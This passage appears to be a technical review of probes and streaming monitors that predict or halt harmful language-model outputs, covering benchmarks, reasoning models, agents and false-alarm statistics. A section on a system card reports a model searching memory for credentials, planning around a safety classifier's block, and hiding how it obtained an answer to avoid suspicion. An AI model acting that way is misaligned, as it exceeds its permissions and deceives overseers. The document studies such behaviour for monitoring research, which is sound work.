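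The first token can also reveal whether the model will refuse, because refusals often open with stock phrases. A text classifier that sees the request and the first token would show how much the hidden states add, but the available text baselines do not settle this. The only one trained on the same labels, RoBERTa, read the first ten tokens of each answer. In a test on pooled data, it scored 49.84% with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training examples, so it had probably learned to give every answer the same label. The other baselines were language models and safety classifiers that had not been trained on those labels. Wang and colleagues say these saw the request and the first ten tokens, but the prompt they print includes only the start of the answer. If that prompt is accurate, ForeSight's advantage could come from information about the request that these baselines lacked.

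Wang and colleagues also applied the trained classifier to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Accuracy was lower there, which they take as evidence that the first token provides extra information. But they did not retrain the classifier for that position, and a classifier trained at one position can do worse at another even if both hidden states contain the same information.

Training on one benchmark and testing on the other four gave an average F1 of 42% to 59% on Llama and 59% to 72% on Qwen3. Much of what the probe learned on Llama was therefore specific to the training benchmark. A probe that mainly detected upcoming harmful answers should transfer better.

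Changing the hidden state had a modest effect on the answers. Moving it away from the direction ForeSight associated with harm lowered the share of harmful answers from 79.3% to 70.0%, while moving it in a random direction lowered the share to 74.4%. In another small test, the software tried to replace the risky first token in 25 cases that had produced harmful answers. It found a low-risk alternative in 21 of them, and 17 of the new answers were safe. The test did not include replacing the first token at random, which might also have made some answers safe.

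### Looking a few tokens ahead

*AERIC* concerns implicit harm, such as unsafe medical advice in a polite and supportive reply. Its monitor computes three linear scores at each token, including *hazard* and *support*. *Hazard* predicts whether harmful text will begin within a fixed number of tokens. If that number is 20 and the harm begins at token 100, tokens 80 to 100 are labelled positive for training. *Support* detects safe and supportive replies, so that emotional language alone does not trigger an alarm.

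The third score, *residual*, subtracts a summary of the prompt's hidden states from the current state. It is trained on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, to give the unsafe reply the higher score. This controls for the prompt better than SafeSwitch or ForeSight does. But the unsafe reply may already contain harmful text, so training can produce a score that detects harm already in the text without predicting harm to come.

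The monitor combines the scores and smooths the result:

g = hazard − α × support + β × residual

new score = 0.3 × g + 0.7 × old score

With Qwen3 8B, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.714 on DiaSafety, a dialogue benchmark, compared with 0.683 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On a benchmark of harmful advice, it had 0.858 compared with 0.822, and most of the improvement came from recognising safe replies. These results do not measure early warning, because they use the score at the end of each reply, and the smoothing gives the last ten tokens about 97% of the weight. The hazard score, the only one trained specifically to look ahead, reached 0.684 on DiaSafety and 0.687 on harmful advice when used alone.

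A separate test measured how soon the monitor flags harmful answers. Its developers chose a threshold that flagged at most 10% of safe examples in calibration data, then ran the monitor on answers to harmful requests from HarmBench and SocialHarmBench. The table shows the percentage of answers that each monitor flagged within the first 8 or 64 tokens.

| Benchmark and model | AERIC, 8 tokens | AERIC, 64 tokens | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 tokens | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 64 tokens |
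|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen3 8B | 57.5 | 64.4 | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| HarmBench, Gemma 4 E4B | 34.4 | 46.6 | 4.4 | 32.8 |
| SocialHarmBench, Qwen3 8B | 63.5 | 68.5 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| SocialHarmBench, Gemma 4 E4B | 67.6 | 73.6 | 6.0 | 29.6 |

These percentages count every alarm as useful, whether the model gave a harmful answer or refused. If the model refused the poison question, AERIC's alarm would count as a success even though it interrupted a refusal, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's correct silence would count as a failure. Between 74% and 93% of AERIC's alarms came within the first eight tokens, when the monitor had little information beyond the request and the opening words of the answer. Some of these alarms may correctly predict harmful text, but the test cannot distinguish them from reactions to the request.

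### Predicting from a harmless opening

*SingProbe Technical Report* contains a more direct test of prediction, using Ant Group's monitor. Cui and colleagues took 500 requests, each paired with the opening of a response. All the openings had been annotated as safe, though 350 of the pairs came from unsafe examples and 150 from safe ones.

The researchers recorded SingProbe's score at the last token of each opening, before Ling-3.0-flash continued it. The model then wrote eight continuations of each opening, and a separate safety classifier judged each completed response. An opening's unsafe share was the percentage of its eight responses judged unsafe, so three unsafe responses gave a share of 37.5%. Sampling several continuations matters because the same opening can lead to both harmful and harmless text.

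About 12% of the continuations were unsafe. The share rose steadily from about 2% for the openings with the lowest scores to 43% for those with the highest. If the safe labels are correct, the openings contained no harmful text for SingProbe to react to.

The probe's score could still depend on the request, because the hidden state at the end of the opening also reflects the request, and the experiment compares openings that answer different requests. But telling the two sources of examples apart would not be enough to explain the result. Even if every unsafe continuation came from the 350 unsafe examples, their average unsafe share would be only about 17%. The highest-scoring group reached 43%, so the score must also have separated some unsafe examples from others. Differences between their requests could explain this, since the model may be more likely to answer some harmful requests than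 others.

Stopping every response in the highest-scoring group would prevent the 43% that turned harmful, but it would also interrupt the 57% that stayed harmless. A better probe could interrupt fewer harmless responses, but some errors would remain because the rest of each response depends partly on chance.

### Pruning risky continuations

A developer could use the score to choose between continuations instead of stopping the response. Cui and colleagues tested this on 16 pairs, each consisting of a request and a safe opening. They used pairs for which three to five of the original eight continuations had been unsafe. For each pair, the model wrote 24 different chunks of 64 tokens, making 384 branches. They scored each branch at the end of its chunk and then sampled eight continuations from it. To simulate safer generation, they discarded the branches with the highest scores and measured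 how often the rest led to unsafe responses.

| Branches discarded | Unsafe with random pruning (%) | Unsafe with SingProbe (%) | Unsafe with the best possible choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 76 | 53 | 53 |
| 90% | about 76 | about 22 | near 0 |

The best possible choice uses the unsafe shares that Cui and colleagues measured afterwards, which no monitor would have during generation. SingProbe's match with that choice at 50% seems less remarkable given that nearly every continuation of the branches it discarded was unsafe. All the branches average 76% unsafe and the half that SingProbe keeps averages 53%, so the discarded half must average about 99%.

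Harmful text already in the chunks would produce this pattern. The safety classifier judged the whole response, so if a chunk contained harmful instructions, all eight of its continuations would count as unsafe. SingProbe would then only have to detect harm that was already there. The opening before the chunk was safe, but the experiment did not require the chunk itself to be safe.

This test controls for the request better than the first one, because 24 branches share each request and opening. It also shows a practical use for the score. If a system generates several candidate chunks before showing any of them to the user, discarding the harmful ones prevents exposure even if the monitor cannot predict anything. The disadvantage is that the system spends compute on text it throws away.

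### Warnings about medical errors

Ant also built a version of SingProbe for AntAngelMed, a medical model with 100 billion parameters. This version scores whether a recognisable medical error is likely within the next 32 tokens, as well as the overall risk and the point at which an error becomes recognisable. When the scores trigger an alarm, the software temporarily steers the model away from tokens favoured by a copy trained on medical errors.

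In responses that contained an error, 55% of the monitor's first alarms came no later than the point at which the error became recognisable. The rest came too late to prevent it. With thresholds chosen to keep false alarms at or below 10%, a detector based on overall risk caught 51.7% of risky responses. With a 1% limit, it caught 12.0%. Full steering turned 12.6% of the original errors into safe answers, but it made 1.8% of the originally safe answers erroneous or uncertain.

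These rates may not apply to jailbreaks, which are a different problem from wrong doses and unsuitable drugs. But the timing result measures whether the warning came before the error, which AERIC's alarm counts and ForeSight's F1 do not.

### Comparing answers to the same request

None of these studies fully distinguishes between what a probe learns from the request and what it learns about the coming text. SafeSwitch and ForeSight compare harmful requests that led to different outcomes. This rules out a probe that flags every harmful request, but the probe could still have learned which requests the model tends to answer. AERIC's paired training and SingProbe's pruning test compare different replies to the same request, but those replies may already contain harm. The main results in *Learning to Stay Safe* do not control for the request.

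A small change to the pruning test would give a much clearer answer. The model could write many short openings for each request, and a judge could remove any that already contained harmful text. Researchers would then score the remaining openings, sample continuations from each, and compare each opening's score with the share of its continuations that were unsafe. If they compared only openings for the same request, the request's topic, severity or wording could not explain any relationship they found.

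A correlation between the probe's early score and later harmful text could still come from the visible words of the opening, since "Sure, here is how" makes a harmful continuation more likely than "There are serious risks". To show that the hidden states contain information beyond those words, the probe would have to predict better than a second model of similar ability given the same text.

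## Does the same gap appear in models that reason first and in agents?

A *reasoning model* writes a *chain of thought*, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before it answers. The gap between recognition and refusal appears in these models too, and is sometimes visible in the chain of thought. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) gives an example from a model called s1.1. The model wrote in its chain of thought that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the harmful instructions anyway.

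Once a model has written in its reasoning that a task is illegal, probe results are harder to interpret, because a probe on later tokens may detect only those words. To separate the model's internal recognition of harm from the effect of the words, researchers would need to know where the model first names the harm. *HarmThoughts* (2026) could help, because it labels each sentence in the reasoning of four open models by its role in moving towards or away from compliance. It covers only the text, so nobody has yet used it to check whether a probe's score rises before the model names the harm.

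The reasoning can also look safe before a harmful answer. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) found this in 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases a monitor has to rely on the request or the hidden states instead of the chain of thought.

Turning on reasoning has little effect on the harm signal in the prompt. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that follows this signal from layer to layer, and the detector's scores fell by only 1 to 2 points when Qwen3 8B ran in reasoning mode. This is unsurprising, because reasoning mode doesn't change the model's weights and the detector finishes before the first reasoning token.

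### The refusal signal at the end of the reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked a refusal signal through the whole chain of thought. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each example, using refusals of AdvBench requests and ordinary answers to UltraChat conversations. With 256 examples, the probe reached over 95% accuracy on held-out data. They then applied it to every token of the request and the reasoning.

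In models with weak safety behaviour, including two small ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the score rose gradually and levelled off. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, the template tokens that mark the end of the reasoning. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family. Two safer models, Phi-4-Reasoning and the reasoning version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, the drop shrank and the model refused more often.

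Yin and colleagues conclude that these models intend to refuse while they reason and that something suppresses the intention at the end. The probe's training data allow another explanation, because they contain only harmful requests that were refused and harmless ones that were answered. A high score in the middle of the reasoning may therefore only mean that the text concerns something harmful, as with Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. At the closing template tokens, the hidden state may mostly reflect what the model is about to do, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues found at the end of the prompt. The score would then fall because the probe is reading a different kind of token, even if the model never intended to refuse. Separate probes for harmfulness and refusal could distinguish these explanations if both were trained on harmful requests that were answered and harmless ones that were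 refused.

To find out what lowers the score, Yin and colleagues isolated each attention head's contribution at the drop:

s = w·Δh + b

Here Δh is what one head alone would add to the hidden state, and w and b come from the refusal probe. A small set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed the hidden state strongly away from refusal. Switching off about 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Without intervention, the two distilled models gave harmful answers to about 32% of requests on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

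This is evidence that the heads contribute to compliance, but it does not show that their effect depends on the model having already judged the content harmful. Yin and colleagues chose heads that push the model away from refusal, so removing them might produce refusals whether or not the model had recognised the harm. They also warn that switching off heads can damage other abilities and removing many can make the output break down.

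They suggest a more practical use for the drop, which is choosing examples for safety training. For each request, they subtracted the final score from the highest score during the reasoning, so a request that peaked at 0.9 and ended at 0.2 got 0.7. They then fine-tuned the distilled models on the 700 examples with the largest differences, out of 40,000. Attack success on JailbreakBench fell to 5.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.0% in the 7-billion one, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% after training on all 40,000. They didn't test 700 examples chosen at random, so a small training set might have worked almost as well without the probe.

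### Predicting the answer from the reasoning

Chan and colleagues tested whether hidden states predict the final answer better than the written reasoning does. They gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer from that point, to see how it would have answered with less reasoning. A separate classifier judged whether each answer was safe.

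Chan and colleagues' linear probe used the last layer's hidden state at the last token of a sentence, compressed to 50 numbers. They compared it with monitors that use the text, including a small language model fine-tuned on the same task, GPT-4.1-nano prompted without examples, and the harmfulness classifiers that come with the benchmarks. The table compares the probe with the best text monitor for each model on StrongReject, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. F1 here measures how well a monitor finds the safe answers. *PR-AUC* summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, and they did not report it for GPT-4.1-nano.

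| Model | Probe F1 (%) | Best text F1 (%) | Probe PR-AUC (%) | Best text PR-AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1 14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1 32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe has the highest F1 for all five models, but for three of them it no longer leads on a measure that covers all thresholds. For those three, part of its F1 advantage may come from a better-placed threshold. The probe was trained on answers from the model it monitors, while the benchmark classifiers only judge whether a text is harmful.

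In a smaller test with 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students. GPT-4.1 and some of the students were given the probe's 100 training examples. Those students did worse than the others, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

Chan and colleagues attribute the poor results of text monitors to *unfaithful* reasoning, meaning reasoning that does not reflect how the model reaches its answer. But a text monitor can also fail because it lacks information about how the model tends to behave. For example, two models could write identical reasoning about an illegal request, and then one could refuse while the other complies. A monitor could not predict which would comply from the text alone, but a probe trained on one model's answers could learn that model's tendency.

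Every request in these tests was harmful, so distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones would not have helped the probe predict whether the model would comply. The experiment is good evidence that a model's upcoming decision can be read from its hidden states, but it provides little evidence about whether the model recognises harmful content.

The decision is partly predictable before the reasoning starts. For the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model, the probe's F1 was about 50% with none of the reasoning and rose steadily to between 75% and 80% with all of it. Chan and colleagues judge that a monitor needs roughly half the reasoning to be reliable. A probe trained on complete chains of thought predicted later behaviour from partial ones better than probes trained specifically for early prediction. This suggests that the model's behaviour is often determined well before it finishes reasoning.

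### Using every token of the reasoning

A single token is a poor place to take a reading during reasoning. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested seven reasoning models, from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When their probe read one token at a time, its score moved by 0.26 on average between neighbouring tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. They therefore transformed each hidden state with a small neural network and kept the largest value so far in each position:

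z_t = max(z₁, …, z_t)

A classifier then scored the combined list, and a final step merged the scores from several layers. The score could still fall, because the classifier could give some of the numbers negative weights.

This raised the AUROC for predicting a harmful answer from 72.0% to 92.5%, averaged over models and training sets. A plain average over tokens did almost as well, at 91.3%. Qwen3-Next-80B, the best of the language models that read the reasoning, averaged about 82%. The probes had training examples and the language models apparently did not, so this comparison also favours the probes.

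Much of the pooled probe's success may come from recognising harmful subject matter. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained one version on texts from a safety dataset, each placed in a question about whether it was harmful. This version was not trained on which requests the model tends to answer, yet it averaged about 92% AUROC, compared with 96% for a probe trained on the model's own behaviour. The test set, WildGuardTest, includes harmless prompts, and a probe can rank many of those correctly from the request alone.

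Harmful answers are harder to catch when the reasoning before them looks safe. At a 5% false positive rate, the pooled probe caught roughly 40% of these cases. A second classifier, which used how the score changed over time, showed no statistically significant improvement. Hidden states can therefore reveal some harmful answers even when the written reasoning looks safe.

### A research agent

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools such as web search or a command line. Harm may be spread over steps that each look ordinary. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, using the reasoning model QwQ-32B in an agent that searches the web and writes reports.

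They trained a linear probe for refusal and another for harmfulness, which reached 89% and 91% accuracy on held-out data. The refusal probe read the last layer at the token that ends the reasoning. They measured a state's distance from each probe's boundary as

d = (w·h + b) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. For refusal, a positive distance means that the state lies on the refusing side.

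When QwQ-32B received harmful questions directly, its hidden states lay mostly on the refusal side of the boundary between refusal and compliance, and about 10% of its outputs lacked a refusal. Adding a role, such as planner or writing assistant, moved the states slightly towards compliance. When the model instead received the concrete tasks each role would perform for the same question, the states crossed the boundary, and 51% to 76% of outputs lacked a refusal. The tasks were worded differently from the questions, so they may also have contained less that the model would refuse.

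The harmfulness probe classified web pages retrieved by the search role as neutral, stayed near its boundary for the research assistant and consistently indicated harm for the writing assistant. But the refusal probe did not indicate that the writing assistant was about to refuse. Chen and colleagues conclude that the assigned role overrides the link between recognising harm and refusing.

The harmfulness probe's training labels weaken this conclusion. Helpful answers to harmful questions were labelled harmful, but harmful questions that the model refused were labelled harmless. The probe may therefore have learned to detect harmful compliance. If so, any harmful answer should produce a harmful reading alongside a low refusal reading, whether or not recognition had failed to trigger a refusal. The writing assistant's input also included the collected material, so the harm was present in the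 text.

### Activations during unauthorised actions

Developers have begun to report similar measurements in *system cards*, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview examines cases in which the user set an ordinary, harmless task and the model broke a rule or exceeded its permissions to complete it. The most serious cases were rare and came from earlier versions of the model.

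Anthropic used two main methods to interpret the hidden states. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks each hidden state into many *features*, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers name each feature after the texts that activate it most. An *activation verbalizer* is a version of the model trained to describe a hidden state in words. Anthropic warns that it can invent details, but treats recurring concepts as solid evidence.

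The card concludes that the model "often recognizes transgressive actions as such while taking them", but its cases support this to different degrees. In one case, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched another program's memory for them. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, but Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model knew the search was wrong. In another, a safety classifier blocked a dangerous setting and the model planned a way around the block. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active, although the plan mentioned neither. However, the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate.

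Evidence of recognition is stronger in a case of concealment. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active during the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating became strongly active. The model submitted the answer without saying how it got it, and widened the stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion were active at the same time. The model's written reasoning also showed recognition, because it openly discussed how precise the model could plausibly appear.

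### Does the signal restrain the model?

Anthropic also changed the strength of some of these features, which most studies of reasoning tokens have not done. In the credentials case, strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model stop and refuse more often. Weakening it also reduced the search for credentials, but because the model never considered the search and continued by ordinary means. In some other cases, moderate strengthening made the bad action more likely, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths.

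Anthropic suggests that such a feature represents both the idea of the action and a negative association with it. A weak signal may introduce the idea without stopping the model, while a strong one triggers a refusal. This would explain how a harm signal can be present during a harmful action without preventing it. It also means a higher reading does not always indicate a safer model. The detailed results come from one transcript, and steering can push features to levels they do not normally reach.

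Anthropic took transcripts that ended just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue them several times. Continuations in which the model deliberated first were generally less likely to include the action. By contrast, the distilled models that Yin and colleagues studied refused more often when their reasoning was cut short. The tasks differed, and so did the training, since developers trained the distilled models to imitate another model's reasoning. Whether reasoning helps a model act on a harm signal probably depends on what training has taught it to do with the reasoning.

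### How these findings differ from probes on harmful text

A probe for harmful answers is designed to detect dangerous content, but an unauthorised action may contain none. For example, reading a program's memory is normal when a developer has asked for help with a crash, but it is a violation when earlier permissions and instructions don't allow it. A list of alarming words would therefore be of little use for detecting such violations.

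Features can still respond to the topic. When Anthropic used them to screen transcripts from training, it flagged those whose highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set, then had to discard groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. The case studies show which features were active in selected incidents but do not report how often the same features activate during similar work that the user has authorised, so they cannot give a false positive rate as a test on labelled answers can.

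Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. The card also describes the model's reasoning text as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. If this trend continues, monitors that read only the reasoning will become less useful, and developers will have more reason to measure hidden states as well.

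## How reliable is stopping a response on the signal?

A streaming monitor can catch most harmful responses within a few sentences. It also stops some harmless ones, and if harmful responses are rare, even a very low false alarm rate can mean most stops are mistakes. A developer therefore needs to measure four things: the share of harmful responses caught, the amount of harmful text the user sees before the stop, the share of harmless responses cut off, and the added delay. Lowering the monitor's threshold for stopping a response catches more harmful responses, and catches them sooner, but cuts off more harmless ones. The developer can protect the user by holding text back until the monitor has checked it, but this adds delay.

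### Many checks on one response

When one flag is enough to end a response, small error rates add up over many checks. Suppose each check has a 0.1% chance of flagging harmless text. If a response gets 200 checks and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

so the monitor would stop 18% of harmless responses.

Real checks are not independent, because neighbouring checks read almost the same text. A harmless answer about pesticide poisoning, for example, may score high for a whole paragraph. If false alarms came in runs of ten checks, about 2% of harmless responses would contain a false alarm. If all 200 checks on a response always gave the same result, the figure would be 0.1%. A developer therefore cannot work out from the error rate per check alone how many harmless responses the monitor will stop. *Sequential statistical inference for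 Large Language Models* (2026) suggests modelling each score in light of the scores before it.

Checking a response repeatedly can produce many false alarms. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, ran several safety classifiers after every sentence and counted a false alarm if a classifier flagged a safe response at any point. On their own benchmark, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 45% of safe responses and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. The same classifiers had F1 scores of 95% and 92% when they judged each complete response once.

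Besides the problem of repetition, unfinished text can look worse than the finished version. An article on fraud might quote a scam message before explaining how to spot it. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes the over-refusal of sensitive but harmless text to this missing context. Training on partial text helps. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025, not the team behind *Kelp*) tested a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete responses. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it read each one once and 36.8% when it checked after every token. The team's own monitor, which was the same size but trained for partial text, wrongly flagged 2.3%.

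### Setting the threshold

A developer can avoid the problem of correlated checks by counting responses instead. The monitor runs through a set of harmless responses, and the developer picks the lowest threshold at which no more than the permitted share triggers any alarm. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, use this rule. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, add a correction for the size of the set:

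n/(n + 1) × observed false alarm rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target rate

Here n is the number of harmless responses. With a target of 0.1%, a threshold can meet the condition only if n is at least 999, even if the monitor raises no false alarms. With 9,999 harmless responses, the monitor may raise up to nine false alarms.

This rule keeps the false alarm rate within the target on average over possible calibration sets, so one set could still give a threshold that is too low. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that holds with a chosen level of confidence. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need roughly 3,000 harmless responses with no false alarms. Both versions depend on future responses resembling the calibration set, so a threshold set on everyday chat may stop far too many answers on a chemistry teacher's website.

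A well-chosen threshold also cannot make up for a score that separates harmful from harmless responses poorly. In the same study, a monitor trained on similar data caught nearly all the harmful responses in one dataset, while Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of successful attacks in a collection of red-teaming conversations. The false alarm targets in one of the experiments ranged from 5% to 50%, which is far too high for a public chatbot.

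### When harmful responses are rare

The share of stops that are correct depends on how common harmful responses are:

correct share = (h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of responses that are harmful, d is the share of harmful responses that the monitor catches (assumed to be 95% in the table), and f is the monitor's false alarm rate per response.

| Harmful responses | False alarm rate | Correct stops per million responses | Wrong stops per million responses | Correct share |
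|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 95 | 23,000 | 0.4% |

If 1 response in 10,000 is harmful and the false alarm rate is 0.1%, about 9% of stops are correct. Catching every harmful response would barely change this figure, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about half. The last row uses the false alarm rate of the monitor that Li and colleagues trained for partial text. That rate may overstate the problem in ordinary use, because more than a third of the harmless responses in their dataset answer harmful requests.

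A monitor can be worth using even if most of the responses it stops are harmless. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, users lose one harmless answer in a thousand. A developer might accept that to block instructions for a biological weapon, but not to block rude jokes. But a single stop from such a monitor is weak evidence that the user did anything wrong, so suspending accounts after one flag would mostly punish innocent people.

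### FineHarm and the Streaming Content Monitor

To judge the timing of a stop, researchers need to know where the harm begins. Li and colleagues built *FineHarm*, a dataset of about 29,000 requests and responses with a label on every token. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, the researchers then marked content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the rest as harmless. They had also tried asking a language model to pick out harmful words, and comparing the word probabilities of an uncensored model and a safety-trained one, but neither method gave reasonable labels.

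The chosen rule is crude. In "Wait until the family leaves, then break the lock", for example, it marks "family" as harmful along with "break" and "lock".

Their *Streaming Content Monitor* is a separate language model, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, that reads the response as it appears. Its results therefore show what a monitor can do with text, not what a probe can do with the hidden states of the model it protects. During training it scores every token and also judges the response as a whole. A penalty keeps the two consistent:

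penalty = −log(1 − r + r × m)

Here r is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful, and m is the highest token score. If r is 0.9, the penalty is 1.27 when m is 0.2 and 0.09 when m is 0.9. Training therefore pushes the monitor to give a high score to at least one token in every response it rates as harmful. With the penalty, the largest monitor caught 97.2% of harmful responses, up from 92.4% without it, but it also flagged 2.3% of harmless ones, up from 0.7%. Part of the improvement may come from flagging more responses overall.

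The monitor stops a response once it has flagged k tokens. As Li and colleagues raised k, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. The monitor stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it stopped them after 18% of their tokens.

These percentages count from the start of the response and, as De Negri and colleagues point out, do not show whether the harm had already begun. If a monitor stops a 400-token response at token 72, or 18% of the way through, the user has seen 72 tokens of harmful content if the harm began at the first token, but none if it would have begun at token 100. A typical harmful response in FineHarm has about 416 words in 21 sentences, so 18% is nearly four sentences, enough for several instructions.

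### SingStreamBench

Ant Group's *SingStreamBench*, introduced in *SingProbe Technical Report*, marks the start of harm more carefully than FineHarm does. Ant's researchers argue that FineHarm's labels contain substantial noise and that harm often depends on context rather than on any single word. They gave a language model the first sentence of a response, then the first two, and so on, until it judged the text so far unsafe. They then marked the harm as beginning at the start of the last sentence added. The core set has 210 manually checked examples, and the full set has 2,428.

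Some examples are also designed to expose monitors that react to the wrong thing. These include harmful requests paired with safe refusals. In others, the response starts safely and stays safe, or gives background information or answers harmless questions before the harmful part. A monitor that reacts only to the request would raise its score too early on many of these examples.

The table breaks down by benchmark the average token AUROC figures given earlier for Qwen3Guard-Stream and the four probes on Ling-3.0-flash.

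| Monitor | FineHarm | SingStreamBench | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, strict | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.845 |
| Probe with the same label on every token | 0.947 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| Probe trained with *Kelp*'s method | 0.951 | 0.909 | 0.898 |
| Probe trained with Anthropic's weighting | 0.956 | 0.953 | 0.934 |
| SingProbe | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.929 |

The five monitors are nearly tied on FineHarm, but the best and worst differ by about 0.09 on SingStreamBench. This suggests that FineHarm can miss large differences in timing, perhaps because its harmful responses usually turn harmful early. Ant built both SingStreamBench and one of the monitors, which is a reason for caution. But Ant's untuned probe and its copy of *Kelp* also fell well behind, so training on Ant's data is not enough to score well on the benchmark.

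SingStreamBench has limits too. Many of its examples join a safe passage to a harmful one, and this abrupt change may be easier to detect than a gradual one. The labels also mark the harmless opening words of the first unsafe sentence as harmful. Most importantly, AUROC does not measure how many harmful tokens the model outputs before it is stopped at a particular threshold.

De Negri and colleagues show that AUROC can be a misleading measure of timing. They studied responses that fall into endless repetition, which is a different failure from harmful content but has a clear starting point. In one model, probes on every layer had an AUROC above 0.96 for whole responses. But in the 256 tokens before the repetition began, the best layer flagged seven times the share of tokens that the worst layer did.

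### How much harmful text gets out

In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) measured how promptly monitors stop unsafe responses at a fixed threshold. Their monitor, StreamGuard, reads the text and estimates how harmful the likely continuations are. They ran it on the 813 unsafe responses that Alibaba had used to test Qwen3Guard-Stream, and counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence. StreamGuard stopped 92.6% of the responses on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. The strict 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped 89.9% on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%.

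In 91% of these responses, the first sentence was already unsafe, so a monitor that flagged every response immediately would never have been late. Both monitors were more selective, with false positive rates of about 4.5% on harmless replies that contained alarming words. That is still 45 times the 0.1% rate in the calculation above, although such replies are much harder to classify than ordinary ones.

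A developer can also keep harmful text from the user by slightly delaying the display of the response. Yu and colleagues hold back each sentence until their monitor has checked it, while the model writes the next one. If the monitor flags the sentence where the harm begins, the user sees none of the harmful text. Averaged over five benchmarks, the monitor flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and 7.4% of safe ones at some point.

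The size of the buffer should match the monitor's delay. The 16-token average in the earlier example reacted at the 12th harmful token, so holding back 12 tokens would hide all 12 from the reader. At 50 tokens per second, the text would start appearing about a quarter of a second late and then continue at normal speed.

A better score allows a shorter buffer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared detectors for false claims at the same false alarm rate. A linear score for each token took 31 tokens to react, a nonlinear one took 18, and a detector that added up evidence from successive tokens took 11 to 13. These delays cover only the false claims that each detector caught, and delays for harmful instructions may differ.

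### Is a probe effectively free?

*Safety Beyond the Interface*, whose large probe reads the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, claims that such a probe is "effectively free". An external classifier adds its running time to the model's, but the paper gives the total time with a probe as

total time = max(model time, probe time)

because the two run at once. The probe took less than 1 millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500.

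The claim is reasonable for the amount of computation, since the probe has only about 0.16% as many parameters as the model and running it on every token would add little arithmetic. The formula is less convincing, because the probe cannot start until the model has computed the hidden state. A system that waits for the probe's result before displaying the token therefore has to add the two times. A millisecond hardly matters for one check per request, but if a model takes 20 milliseconds per token, waiting up to a millisecond at every token adds as much as 5% to the generation time. A system that does not wait avoids this delay but may display some text before the probe has checked it.

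The paper gives no measurements under heavy load. SingProbe's tests with up to 32 simultaneous requests, described earlier, are stronger evidence that probes can add little overhead.

The probe's errors are a larger cost than its computation.

| Dataset | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 99.7 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| BeaverTails | 84.1 | 81.4 | 82.7 |
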